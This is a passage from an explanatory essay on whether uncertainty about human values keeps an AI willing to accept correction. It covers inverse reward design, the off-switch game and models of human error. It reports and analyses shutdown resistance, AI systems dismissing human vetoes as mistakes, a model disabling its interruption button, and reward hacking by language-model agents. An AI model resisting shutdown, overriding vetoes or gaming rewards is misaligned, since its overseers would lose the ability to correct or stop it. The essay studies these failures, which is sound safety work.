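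Programmers who discover that T is wrong might want to edit the prior that leads to it, but the AI has an incentive to prevent this too, because a new prior would lead to a different goal, which the AI judges by its present standards. The figure of 0.70 assumes that people would have to manage without help after a shutdown, but they would probably repair the faulty AI and restart it. If the repaired AI pursued one of the same three goals and did it well, shutting down might be worth 0.97, which would beat resisting. But if the repair added a goal to which the current AI gives no probability, the current AI would expect the repaired one to work toward something worthless. So the prospect of repair encourages an AI to accept shutdown when its hypothesis space is sound, but may encourage it to resist when the hypothesis space itself needs repair.

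### The dispute over whether this is a flaw

In the exchange that Alexander published, Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better one. He argued that an AI with a suitably broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the prior left out people's exact preferences, it might include a close substitute. If maximising that substitute gave people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

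Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the plan of learning first. He pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, which might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that people would allow it to keep observing, it should propose doing so and wait for their answer. Russell saw no problem with observation that is guaranteed to be harmless.

This reply relies on the AI's trust in the human's judgement. If the human is perfectly rational and understands the whole plan, then her veto shows that the plan is worth less than shutting down, and the AI's estimate of 0.95 must be wrong. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, a confident AI can dismiss the veto as one of them. The observing may also be harmless in itself; people are objecting to what the AI will do afterwards.

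Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect the prior to be nearly right. He expects that under any rule anyone currently knows how to state, the AI's final average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He agreed with Russell that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, and so easier to get right. An AI with the right rule could safely act alone, but if the rule contained a mistake, the AI would not let people correct it. Alexander did not take a side, but concluded that Yudkowsky and Russell differ mainly on whether an AI could end up with a model of human values that is both wrong and impossible to correct.

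Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. In Arbital's example, the AI gives the true human goal a probability of zero, which any supporter of value uncertainty would regard as a serious error. Vendrov removes the error by assuming that the true goal is one of the three the AI considers. The AI then resists shutdown because it expects to do better than people would, whichever goal is right. If that expectation is correct, shutting it down would be bad for people by their own standards, and if not, the AI's beliefs are at fault. A bug could cause such false beliefs, but a bug could defeat almost any safety method. Vendrov takes more seriously the possibility that developers will select systems for their ability to get things done rather than for accurate beliefs, which would produce capable AIs that judge their own uncertainty poorly.

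Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely accepts this account of where the difficulty lies but still thinks the objection is a good one. Many researchers want an AI to accept correction because they doubt that anyone can specify how to learn human values, and they hope a correctable AI would make that unnecessary. The objection shows that uncertainty about values doesn't make it unnecessary, because the designer still needs a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited evidence. Christiano allows that uncertainty could be useful if that limit is far away. People might use the time to improve their models of human values, so that at each stage an AI acting on the best current model would be good enough.

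Nobody in the dispute claims that a capable value learner would defer forever, and Vendrov concedes that it might be right to refuse to defer. The disagreement is over how likely the learning procedure is to be right, and the behaviour of learners with the wrong hypothesis space is a reason for caution about that.

### An AI that has learned our values

It is hard to say why an AI that has learned what people want should still obey a mistaken order. Commenting on michaelcohen's post, Rohin Shah says that he doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. He doubts value uncertainty for other reasons. Designers can't guarantee that the prior includes the truth, and no fact about the world determines how an AI should interpret behaviour as evidence of values. If both problems were solved, he would be content with an AI that prevented people from shutting it down, which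 he calls "aligned but not corrigible" (corrigible means willing to accept correction).

Such an AI might still have reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine that knows exactly what people value may lack some fact about the world that they know, and so may do something they know would be disastrous. *The Veto Variable* similarly distinguishes between two things an override can give an AI, evidence about its goal and correction of its errors in pursuing that goal. An AI could be sure of the goal and still value the correction. But this reason weakens as the AI comes to know more and make fewer mistakes than its overseers, and it may fail altogether when the AI has private information, the situation that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models.

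The harder problem is that people would have to know that the AI had learned their values, and they can't infer this from its confidence. Neth makes a related point about the off-switch game, which attracted interest because it seemed to spare designers from writing down the right reward function. If there is any chance that a human's answer is misleading, whether the AI defers depends on its prior, and a correct prior may be just as hard to write down.

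### Three tests for a proposal

The argument gives three conditions that a method has to meet if uncertainty is to keep a capable AI deferential.

1. **The uncertainty lasts.** It has to survive the evidence that the AI will gather, including evidence it can foresee gathering. Some uncertainty is necessary when the human makes mistakes, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* shows, but it isn't sufficient.

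2. **Human correction still carries information about what the AI doesn't know.** An order to stop must be more likely when the AI is wrong than when it is right, and wrong in a way that matters to its decision. In the off-switch game with a bell-curve belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the AI never does best by waiting if the human is, on average, less likely to permit an action as its value rises. The paperclip maker fails this test in a different way, because people can tell it about colours but nothing they say will make it question the paperclips.

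3. **That information is worth more than what the AI could learn or do without the human.** Wängberg and colleagues compare the AI's confidence in its own decision with its confidence in the human's, but a capable AI also has to count what it could find out by other means. In the illustrative example, a method would have to close the gap between 0.70 and 0.95. It could make human judgement more valuable to the AI, or make it impossible for the AI to get the same information while avoiding shutdown. Greater capability tends to widen the gap, because an AI that is better at inferring what people want, and at acting on it, gains more from working alone.

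## Does treating a written reward as evidence keep the learner humble?

A value learner can treat the reward function its engineers write as evidence of what they want, rather than as the definition, and stay unsure about whatever they never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) worked out how much a robot should infer from a written reward function. They call the written function a proxy reward, and the function that describes what the designer wants the true reward.

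In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and penalises it for driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

### What a proxy reward reveals

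Alice adjusts her reward function until the robot behaves well on her training map. The final version shows which behaviour she wanted on that map, but it is poor evidence about anything else, because any other function that produced the same behaviour would have satisfied her as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that the better the robot behaves by the designer's true standards when it maximises a proxy in the training environment, the more likely she is to write that proxy.

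The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain the robot crosses. Let w be the true weights and v the weights in Alice's proxy. Let φ(v) be the average feature counts when the robot maximises v on the training map. The true value of that behaviour is w·φ(v), and the likelihood is

Pr(v | w) ∝ exp(w·φ(v)/β)

Here β is Alice's noise level, applied to the proxies she writes. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over the true weights:

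Pr(w | v) ∝ Pr(w) × exp(w·φ(v)/β) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice might have written. Without it, the robot would favour weights that make all behaviour look good. Calculating it exactly would require a separate plan for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other sums over possible paths instead. In effect, the robot works out what it would do on the training map with Alice's proxy, pretends it has watched an expert do this 1/β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations. A noise level β of 0.1 corresponds to ten demonstrations, and a noise level of 1 to one.

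Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of grass and one over eight squares of dirt. Each dirt square costs 1, and the robot thinks each grass square costs either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The dirt route is better by 4 if grass costs 3 and worse by 4 if grass costs 1. Alice has only two proxies to choose from, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot over dirt. The robot's probability that grass costs 3 then rises from 50% to 73% at β = 4, or to 98% at β = 1. A robot that overestimates its designer's reliability will therefore be too confident in its conclusions.

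### Why the weight on lava stays open

No path that a proxy could produce on Alice's map crosses lava, so the lava count in φ(v) is always zero. The true weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the exponential and in every term of Z(w), and it doesn't affect the likelihood. The posterior on lava's weight equals the prior, provided that the prior treats this weight as independent of the others. If the robot initially assigned equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10, it still does after reading the proxy.

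The formula gives the same answer whatever number Alice writes for lava, because proxies with lava weights of 0 and −100 produce identical behaviour on a map without lava. An engineer who remembers lava and adds a penalty therefore teaches the robot nothing about lava unless they also add a map that contains it.

Features that always occur together cause a similar ambiguity. If two sensors report grass on every grassy square, the robot can learn the total penalty for grass from the training map but not how to divide it between the sensors, so it has to stay unsure which sensor to trust where they disagree.

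### Why the robot has to plan for the worst

This uncertainty doesn't protect the robot if it simply maximises expected reward, because it would then act as though the average weights were certain, as Russell's point about averages implies. The table shows three routes on a new map, with the same three possible values for any terrain missing from the training map. The true values are −10 a square for lava and +10 for gold.

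| Route | Value by the literal proxy | Average value | Worst-case value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 squares of dirt | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| 3 squares of lava | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| 3 squares of gold | 0 | 0 | −30 | +30 |

The averaging robot, like the literal one, does not prefer dirt to lava. To make the uncertainty affect the robot's choice, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add worst-case planning. The robot draws a set of possible weights from its posterior and chooses the path with the highest value under the least favourable of them, which is the path over dirt.

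The robot also drives around the gold. Alice's map contained neither material, so the robot has the same beliefs about both, and a rule that makes it avoid one makes it avoid the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would fix it.

Sampling limits the protection. If the posterior probability that lava is deadly is only 1%, 100 draws will miss that possibility about 37% of the time.

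The robot's behaviour also depends on the designer's choice of zero point. If the designer measures every option relative to one action, that action scores 0 under every hypothesis, and the robot chooses it unless some alternative scores higher under all of them. When the zero point is the starting position, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. In preliminary trials, robots did best when the zero point was typical behaviour on the training map, which makes familiar behaviour the fallback. Both zero points make the robot cautious without having it consult Alice.

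### The Lavaland experiments

The 2017 experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning. Each of the latter used one of the two approximations. They measured the share of runs in which each robot touched lava.

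In two simple conditions, the robot's sensors identified the terrain directly. The first condition introduced lava as a new terrain. In the second, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In both conditions, the robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot. In the second, they headed for targets on which both sensors agreed.

Real robots rarely have a sensor for each thing that matters, so in two harder conditions the robot received only a list of 50 numbers for each square, with a different statistical pattern for each terrain. The designer intended the target to be worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one condition, she fitted a reward function to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The literal robot assigned lava an arbitrary value. Inverse reward design again reduced contact with lava, even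 though none of the robot's inputs labelled it.

In the last condition, the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then attached rewards to the labels. Every method did worse. With many squares to label, the classifier was likely to mistake at least one patch of lava for the target, which drew the literal robot towards the lava. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to find weights on the raw numbers that reproduced the classifier's behaviour while also estimating how uncertain those weights were.

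These are small simulations with artificial designers whose errors are assumed to be random, whereas real engineers may all forget the same thing. The method also needs a hypothesis space that contains at least a good approximation to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of three colours matches what Alice wants, so both the robot's beliefs about the reward and its uncertainty about them would be wrong.

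### Asking the designer

A robot that avoids gold because nobody mentioned it could ask about it instead. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of questions. In the paper's example, Alice wants software that buys her plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the software picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight, from a training list, but she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights.

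Ordinary inverse reward design would leave the software unsure about overnight flights, because it learns only that the $7 ticket was best. The active version asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both give poor results. One would buy a $6 overnight ticket and the other an $8 daytime ticket. When she chooses the second, the software learns that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight. The software chooses each question based on how much information it expects to gain from the answer.

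Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers who answered up to 20 questions. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen questions that offered only a few options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Well-chosen questions did better still and often identified the true reward exactly. But when the software wrongly assumed that the true reward was a simple weighted sum, its uncertainty fell as expected while its choices in new environments stayed poor. The questions had made it confident in a wrong reward, as observations did to the household robot that sorted newspapers.

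Those questions all concern a single training environment, so they can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose new environments too. It looks for an environment where it expects the designer's answer to be most informative, often one where the current proxy fails, and asks her to revise the reward. In a simplified driving task, this exposed difficult cases and improved the reward faster than waiting for failures. But the robot can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that if the world differs drastically from the simulated environments, the car may still fail after release in ways nobody anticipated.

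Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined questions with cautious planning and carried the posterior from one batch of environments to the next. With simulated answers, the robot found the exact reward after 10 to 30 updates, or about 40 when each batch introduced new features. While unsure, the cautious robot took safe routes that earned much less reward, and sometimes it stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal. When it became almost sure of the reward, this loss of reward abruptly disappeared, and so did the difference between the cautious robot and an ordinary one.

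Later work keeps the idea of correcting a proxy with a few well-chosen questions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method in which people compare the behaviour the proxy produces with that of a trusted reference policy. The method then changes the reward only where the proxy scored something too highly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead proposes training against a set of plausible rewards, without asking the designer any further questions.

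### Words as proxies

People give language models requests more often than reward functions, but a request can serve as a proxy in the same way. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulate an expert who teaches a novice to forage for mushrooms. The expert may name a mushroom to pick or describe a feature, for example saying that blue ones are bad. She tends to give instructions when she is thinking only about the current patch, and to describe features when she is thinking about many future patches. A listener who knows how far ahead she is thinking can infer more than she literally said.

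A listener who misjudges the speaker's horizon can do worse than one who takes her literally. If she meant only the present patch and the listener assumes she was teaching for the future, the listener overgeneralises. Inverse reward design has the same weakness, because the robot has to know which environments the designer had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that Alice tested on volcanoes, it will treat the missing lava penalty as deliberate. Sumers and colleagues reduce the risk by having the listener infer the speaker's horizon along with her preferences, which makes the listener's conclusions more tentative.

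*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) reports an experiment with 2,772 human utterances. Interpreting instructions as evidence about the speaker's preferences raised the average reward by 0.42 compared with a literal reading. Interpreting descriptions this way lowered the reward by 0.07, partly because the listener gave substantial probability to values other than the one the speaker had stated.

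Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. They say these models don't reliably track uncertainty about what users want. Their agent keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language, and ranks, adds and deletes goals as the conversation continues, so the hypothesis space doesn't have to be fixed in advance. But the same language model proposes the goals and judges how likely they are, so any goal it doesn't propose stays off the list, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that the agent's beliefs are guaranteed to converge. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent also treats a request as evidence, and on household tasks it satisfied about 6 percentage points more of users' preferences than an agent that always asked.

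The reward models that developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are proxies as well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes methods that train several such models and take their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. It argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards. The lowest-score rule resembles the one in Lavaland, but models trained on the same comparisons may all make the same mistake, and then they won't disagree about it.

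Without such methods, language models often behave like the literal robot. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave models text versions of small grid worlds in which the visible reward differs from the designer's hidden objective. In a world where a supervisor is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible reward and 13 on the hidden one. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap. In a separate lava task, in which the layout changed, GPT-5-mini recognised the lava but misjudged its own position and moved into it, a failure that doubt about rewards would not fix.

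Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, added a second source of evidence, a one-bit warning whenever an action was dangerous. In one grid world, pressing a button disables the mechanism that can interrupt the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically pressed it, although this lengthened the route from 8 steps to 12, and reflecting on its rewards didn't change that. After a few rounds with warnings, it stopped pressing the button. The model writes what it learns as rules for itself, which might say, for example, that a certain square is hazardous. It avoided the button because of a rule about a hazard and didn't have to doubt its goal.

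### From caution to deference

Under inverse reward design, a robot stays unsure about whatever its training environments left open, indefinitely if no one provides evidence about it. If Alice wrote a separate proxy for each of five maps like the one in the worked example, the odds that grass costs 3 would reach about 148 to 1 at β = 4. One map with lava would start to reduce the uncertainty about lava in the same way. The active methods speed this up on purpose, and their designers count it a success when the robot identifies the reward exactly. The approach therefore fails the first test, that uncertainty should outlast the evidence the AI can expect to gather.

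A capable AI may not need Alice's maps. The robot's posterior on lava equals its prior only if the proxy is its only evidence, and an AI that has read about lava already knows that people don't want their robots driven into it. That knowledge would solve the problem of the gold, but it would also remove much of the AI's uncertainty before the designer had answered any questions.

The active methods do well on the second test, whether human correction carries information about what the AI doesn't know, within their hypothesis space. Alice's answers concern the weights that are still uncertain. The robot can't learn from an order to stop in the same way, because the likelihood covers only the reward functions she writes. If no training environment includes a shutdown, and the robot represents shutdown as a separate feature, the value of shutdown stays as uncertain as that of lava. A worst-case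 planner then has a reason to avoid being switched off. If tampering with the switch is also unfamiliar, the planner has a similar reason to leave it intact, and the prior and the zero point determine which reason prevails. Alice could include shutdowns in training and reward the robot for accepting them, but its compliance would then come from a learned preference and be only as reliable as that preference.

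The third test compares the human's information with what the AI could learn or do without her. In these experiments the designer is the only source of answers, so asking her is worthwhile. But an AI that asks questions until it knows the reward and then maximises it is following the plan that scored 0.95 in the earlier example, except that it doesn't avoid shutdown while it learns. Nothing in inverse reward design would make the AI wait for permission once it expects to learn the rest by itself.

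## Does staying unsure how rational people are preserve deference?

Inverse reward design assumes the robot knows how reliable its designer is. Some researchers instead have the robot estimate a person's reliability and preferences together. When she does something the robot can't explain, it attributes part of her behaviour to noise and revises its estimate of her preferences less.

### Why a learner needs a theory of human error

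A choice is evidence of a preference only if the learner has some idea of how people choose. A man who keeps losing at chess may want to lose, or he may be a bad player who wants to win. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a learner can't separate a person's values from their biases by observing behaviour alone, so designers have to supply an assumption about how behaviour relates to values.

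Most learners assume noisy rationality, the model of human error from the off-switch game, and treat the noise level β as a known number. A learner that is unsure of β assigns a probability to each combination of preferences and noise level, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At a very high noise level, a person chooses at random whatever her preferences are. If the learner thinks the noise is that high, her behaviour doesn't change its beliefs about her preferences.

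Uncertainty about its owner's rationality would have helped the household robot that sorts newspapers. The robot became almost certain of "keep them all" after its owner took back 30 papers out of 50, although she wanted only the ones with unfinished crosswords. Suppose it had also begun with a 50% probability that her choices were coin tosses. Both of its theories about her wishes fit her choices so badly that it would now favour coin tosses by about 4 million to 1. It would know nothing about crosswords, but it would still be evenly split between keeping the papers and throwing them away, instead of having settled on a wrong answer.

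Consistent behaviour removes this doubt. If she takes back the first five papers, the robot becomes 95% sure that she wants them all, and after ten it is 99.7% sure. Doubt about her reliability therefore protects the robot from becoming confident in a hypothesis that fits her behaviour badly, but it doesn't protect the robot for long if a wrong hypothesis fits her behaviour well.

### Correcting a robot arm by hand

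*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a robot arm that learns from people pushing it. The arm carries a cup and plans its path using a few features, such as the cup's height above the table. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If her push also happens to lower the cup, an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the cup lower.

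Calculating a joint belief over preferences and noise levels takes too long while the arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues split the problem into two steps. First, the robot finds the gentlest push, u\*, that would have changed its known features as much as her actual push, u, did. It then estimates her noise level as

β = 2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) / k

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so it gives a low estimate. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup slightly would waste effort if lowering it were the aim, so it gives a high one. In the second step, the robot converts the estimate into a probability that she meant to correct a feature it knows about, and scales its learning accordingly. If that probability is zero, it learns nothing from the push.

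To calibrate the second step, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm while it followed a fixed path. Each person tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The researchers then calculated what the robot would have estimated with different features missing. The noise estimates were significantly higher when the robot lacked the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). Those pushes still changed the features it did have, so learning from every push would have taught the robot things nobody intended.

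The main experiment compared a robot that estimated noise with one that assumed every correction made sense. Twelve people who had never used the arm tried both, in random order. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, and measured how much the features of the robot's path differed from those of the desired path.

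When the robot had the relevant feature, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated noise made significantly smaller errors (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less unintended learning with that robot, including less need to undo their own corrections. They didn't rate it better at understanding or completing the task, which makes sense because ignoring a puzzling correction doesn't reveal what the person wanted.

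### When the wrong explanation fits

The robot can analyse a full demonstration afterwards, so it has more time for calculation. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) gave the robot a joint belief over 19 sets of preferences and nine noise levels. Another 12 people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent preferences about efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

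When the researchers asked people to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations, each taken alone, led the robot to infer the right preference and a low noise level. When they asked people to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, the robot correctly spread its belief almost evenly over all its hypotheses and inferred a high noise level. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and one of them led the robot to conclude confidently that the person cared about the laptop.

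The robot can mistake a preference missing from its hypothesis space for slight noise, which Bobu and colleagues call perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. This mistake becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows, because some hypothesis will usually fit. Only a large and varied set of human input would expose it. A highly capable learner would probably have a very rich hypothesis space, so it would seldom see the unexplained behaviour that triggers this kind of doubt.

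The method also can't distinguish a robot that lacks a preference from one that has the wrong model of how people err. The tasks were simple and involved few features. The researchers had to calibrate the correction method on people whose intentions they already knew.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when the noise estimate is high, a robot working jointly with someone might stop and ask what they mean, while a robot assisting someone might "simply dismiss human corrections that it cannot explain" and carry on with its task. Dismissing a badly aimed push on a coffee cup may be reasonable, but an AI that dismissed an order to stop because it could not explain it would not be deferring.

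### What the doubt does to the off-switch game

In the off-switch game, the value of waiting is the average of U multiplied by the probability that the human permits the action. This is linear in the probability of permission. If the AI's beliefs about her noise level are independent of its beliefs about U, its incentive to defer is therefore the average of the incentives it would have at each noise level:

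Δ = Pr(β₁) × Δ(β₁) + Pr(β₂) × Δ(β₂) + …

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the AI's average estimate of the action's value is μ = 1.

| AI's uncertainty, σ | Δ if β = 0 | Δ if β = 1 | Δ if the AI thinks both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.40 | +0.21 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | +0.004 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

The very unsure AI waits for the human in every case. The more confident AI would wait for a flawless human, but it bypasses one who has an even chance of being noisy. It would wait only if it were more than 98% sure that she was flawless. The AI's incentive to defer is an average over its hypotheses about how noisy she is, so it can't exceed the incentive it would have if it were certain of the most favourable one.

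An AI's deference depends on the kind of errors it expects the human to make, as well as how many. In the model of Wängberg and colleagues, an AI that is inclined to act does worse by waiting for the human only if she stops a good action, so its deference weakens only if it thinks she might do that. If it believes that her only errors are letting bad actions through, it has no reason to bypass her, however often she errs.

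With a bell-curve belief and the standard formula for human error, the AI waits exactly when

σ² > 2|μ|β

To see why, take an AI that favours acting and compare two possibilities: the action is worth +u, or it is worth −u. Before any veto, the AI's odds for +u over −u are exp(2μu/σ²). A veto is exp(u/β) times as likely if the action is worth −u as it is if the action is worth +u. The veto can therefore reverse the AI's judgement only if 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ², whatever the value of u.

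Doubting the human has two opposite effects on this condition. It slows the fall in σ², because the AI gives less weight to what she says, but it also raises β. In the earlier example of learning from remarks, the AI began with σ² = 4 and, with β = 1, stopped waiting after the fifth remark. Suppose it instead believes that her remarks and vetoes are twice as noisy. Each remark then carries a quarter of the weight, so σ² falls more slowly. But the AI now waits only while σ² is above 4, so it stops waiting after the first remark.

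If the AI doubted only her remarks and trusted her vetoes as before, it would keep waiting through about 16 remarks instead of four. This would help, but a designer would have to justify the AI's belief that she is more reliable when she presses a switch than when she explains what she wants.

### Errors that point in one direction

Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does limited harm to what the AI learns. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner that assumes the wrong noise level recovers the same preferences on a different scale, as if the person cared more or less about everything. Systematic biases are more dangerous because they can make a person seem to want something she doesn't.

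*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner watched them act in small random worlds and computed an exact posterior over 64 possible rewards. When it treated biased people as noisy, its posterior could be less accurate than its prior. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to one reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see the other. A learner that assumes noise infers that the reward she ignored can't be worth much more to her than the one she chose.

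In many cases the learner did much better once it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Biased behavior could also reveal more about people's preferences than perfectly rational behavior would. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the learner found out almost nothing. Among short-sighted drivers, those who strongly valued speed went off the road to overtake while the others merged, which gave the learner about half of the information it needed to identify their preferences. Better models of human error can therefore make a value learner more accurate, but they also reduce its uncertainty sooner.

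Standard models of human choice are wrong in most applications, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the preferences a learner infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that the distortion can be large in tasks with continuous actions. Whatever actions the learner observes, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as it assumes, but whose preferences it infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the learner's model only at the exact actions the learner observed, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in that way.

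Their second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that the person's behaviour depends smoothly on her preferences. For example, if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more shouldn't make her choose vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred preferences is then at most

(2/c) × D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between her behaviour and the learner's model of it, and c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the best-fitting preferences. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the number of observations, so more evidence won't necessarily correct a mistake caused by a wrong model.

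Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They recorded 10 people playing, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play. Its error fell steadily as its model of the players became more realistic.

The theorem assumes that enough evidence could identify the preferences uniquely, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result puts that assumption in doubt. Hong and colleagues also found simple navigation problems that violate the smoothness condition. They warn that relying on the bound there could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

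### Recent attempts to model the human better

Newer work tries to improve the model of the human instead of assuming a single noise level. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know the person's goal, so that the learner can see how people err, which ordinary behaviour can't show. This will help the learner interpret a stop order only if people err when giving one in the same way as they did in the training tasks.

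*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates reliability and preferences together from the kind of comparisons that developers use to train language models. The joint likelihood is generally not convex, so an optimiser may settle on a combination of preferences and reliability that doesn't explain the data best.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot uses a separate reliability value for each feature in each question. Before asking, it assumes the person will pay attention to only certain features, and it treats her answer as evidence about those features alone. If she answers because of a feature the robot expected her to ignore, it will attribute her answer to the wrong feature.

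People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that watches such a person. If the AI assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can find good actions by copying her most recent choice, but no method can guarantee that it will learn how much she values the alternatives. To learn that, it needs a stronger assumption, such as that she eventually becomes noisily rational with a known noise level. An AI needs those values to calculate Δ, so its decision to defer may depend on such an assumption.

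### When the AI blames the person

A learner that doubts both its own judgement and the human's has to decide which to revise when they disagree. Suppose an AI is 98% sure that an action is good. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that the human judges perfectly and a 10% chance that she decides by tossing a coin. If she vetoes the action, Bayes' rule raises the AI's probability that she is tossing a coin from 10% to 74%, and the AI is still 72% sure that the action is good. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, it would rather go ahead.

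An AI that began undecided about the action would instead become 95% sure it was bad after the same veto, without changing its opinion of her. Her objection therefore persuades the AI least when the AI is already confident, which is when a mistaken AI most needs correcting. Carey's faulty AI, which treated an order to take the safe option as one of the human's rare mistakes, is an extreme case.

She can overcome suspected noise by repeating herself. If each coin toss is independent, three vetoes in a row reduce the AI's confidence that the action is good to 40%. Repetition doesn't work against a suspected bias. Suppose the AI instead assigns a 10% probability that she objects to every action of this kind, good or bad. After her first veto, it is 83% sure that the action is good, and it remains 83% sure after the hundredth, because a biased person would have objected every time.

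A more capable AI could try to work out how rational people are by studying their errors, for instance through the large scientific literature on human biases. This would reduce its uncertainty about human rationality, just as other evidence reduces its uncertainty about preferences. Some ambiguity between values and biases would remain because no behaviour can resolve it, but Arbital argues that uncertainty of this kind gives an AI no reason to consult anyone.

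Learning how rational people are might also weaken the learner's deference. If it found that people often stop good actions by mistake, it would have more reason to ignore them. To keep deferring as it grew more confident in its own judgement, it would have to become correspondingly surer that their vetoes were not false alarms. A designer who makes it doubt human rationality makes it less sure of this.

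## Do broader priors or slower learning keep a learner humble?

A designer can also change how the learner's beliefs narrow without changing its model of the human. There are four easily confused ways to do this. The designer can give every possibility a nonzero probability, let the learner represent more kinds of preference, make it learn less from each piece of evidence, or widen its posterior when its sources contradict each other.

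### Leaving room for the unlikely

Cromwell's rule is the statistical maxim that only logical truths and falsehoods should be assigned a probability of 1 or 0. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Russell relied on this when he argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out every better one.

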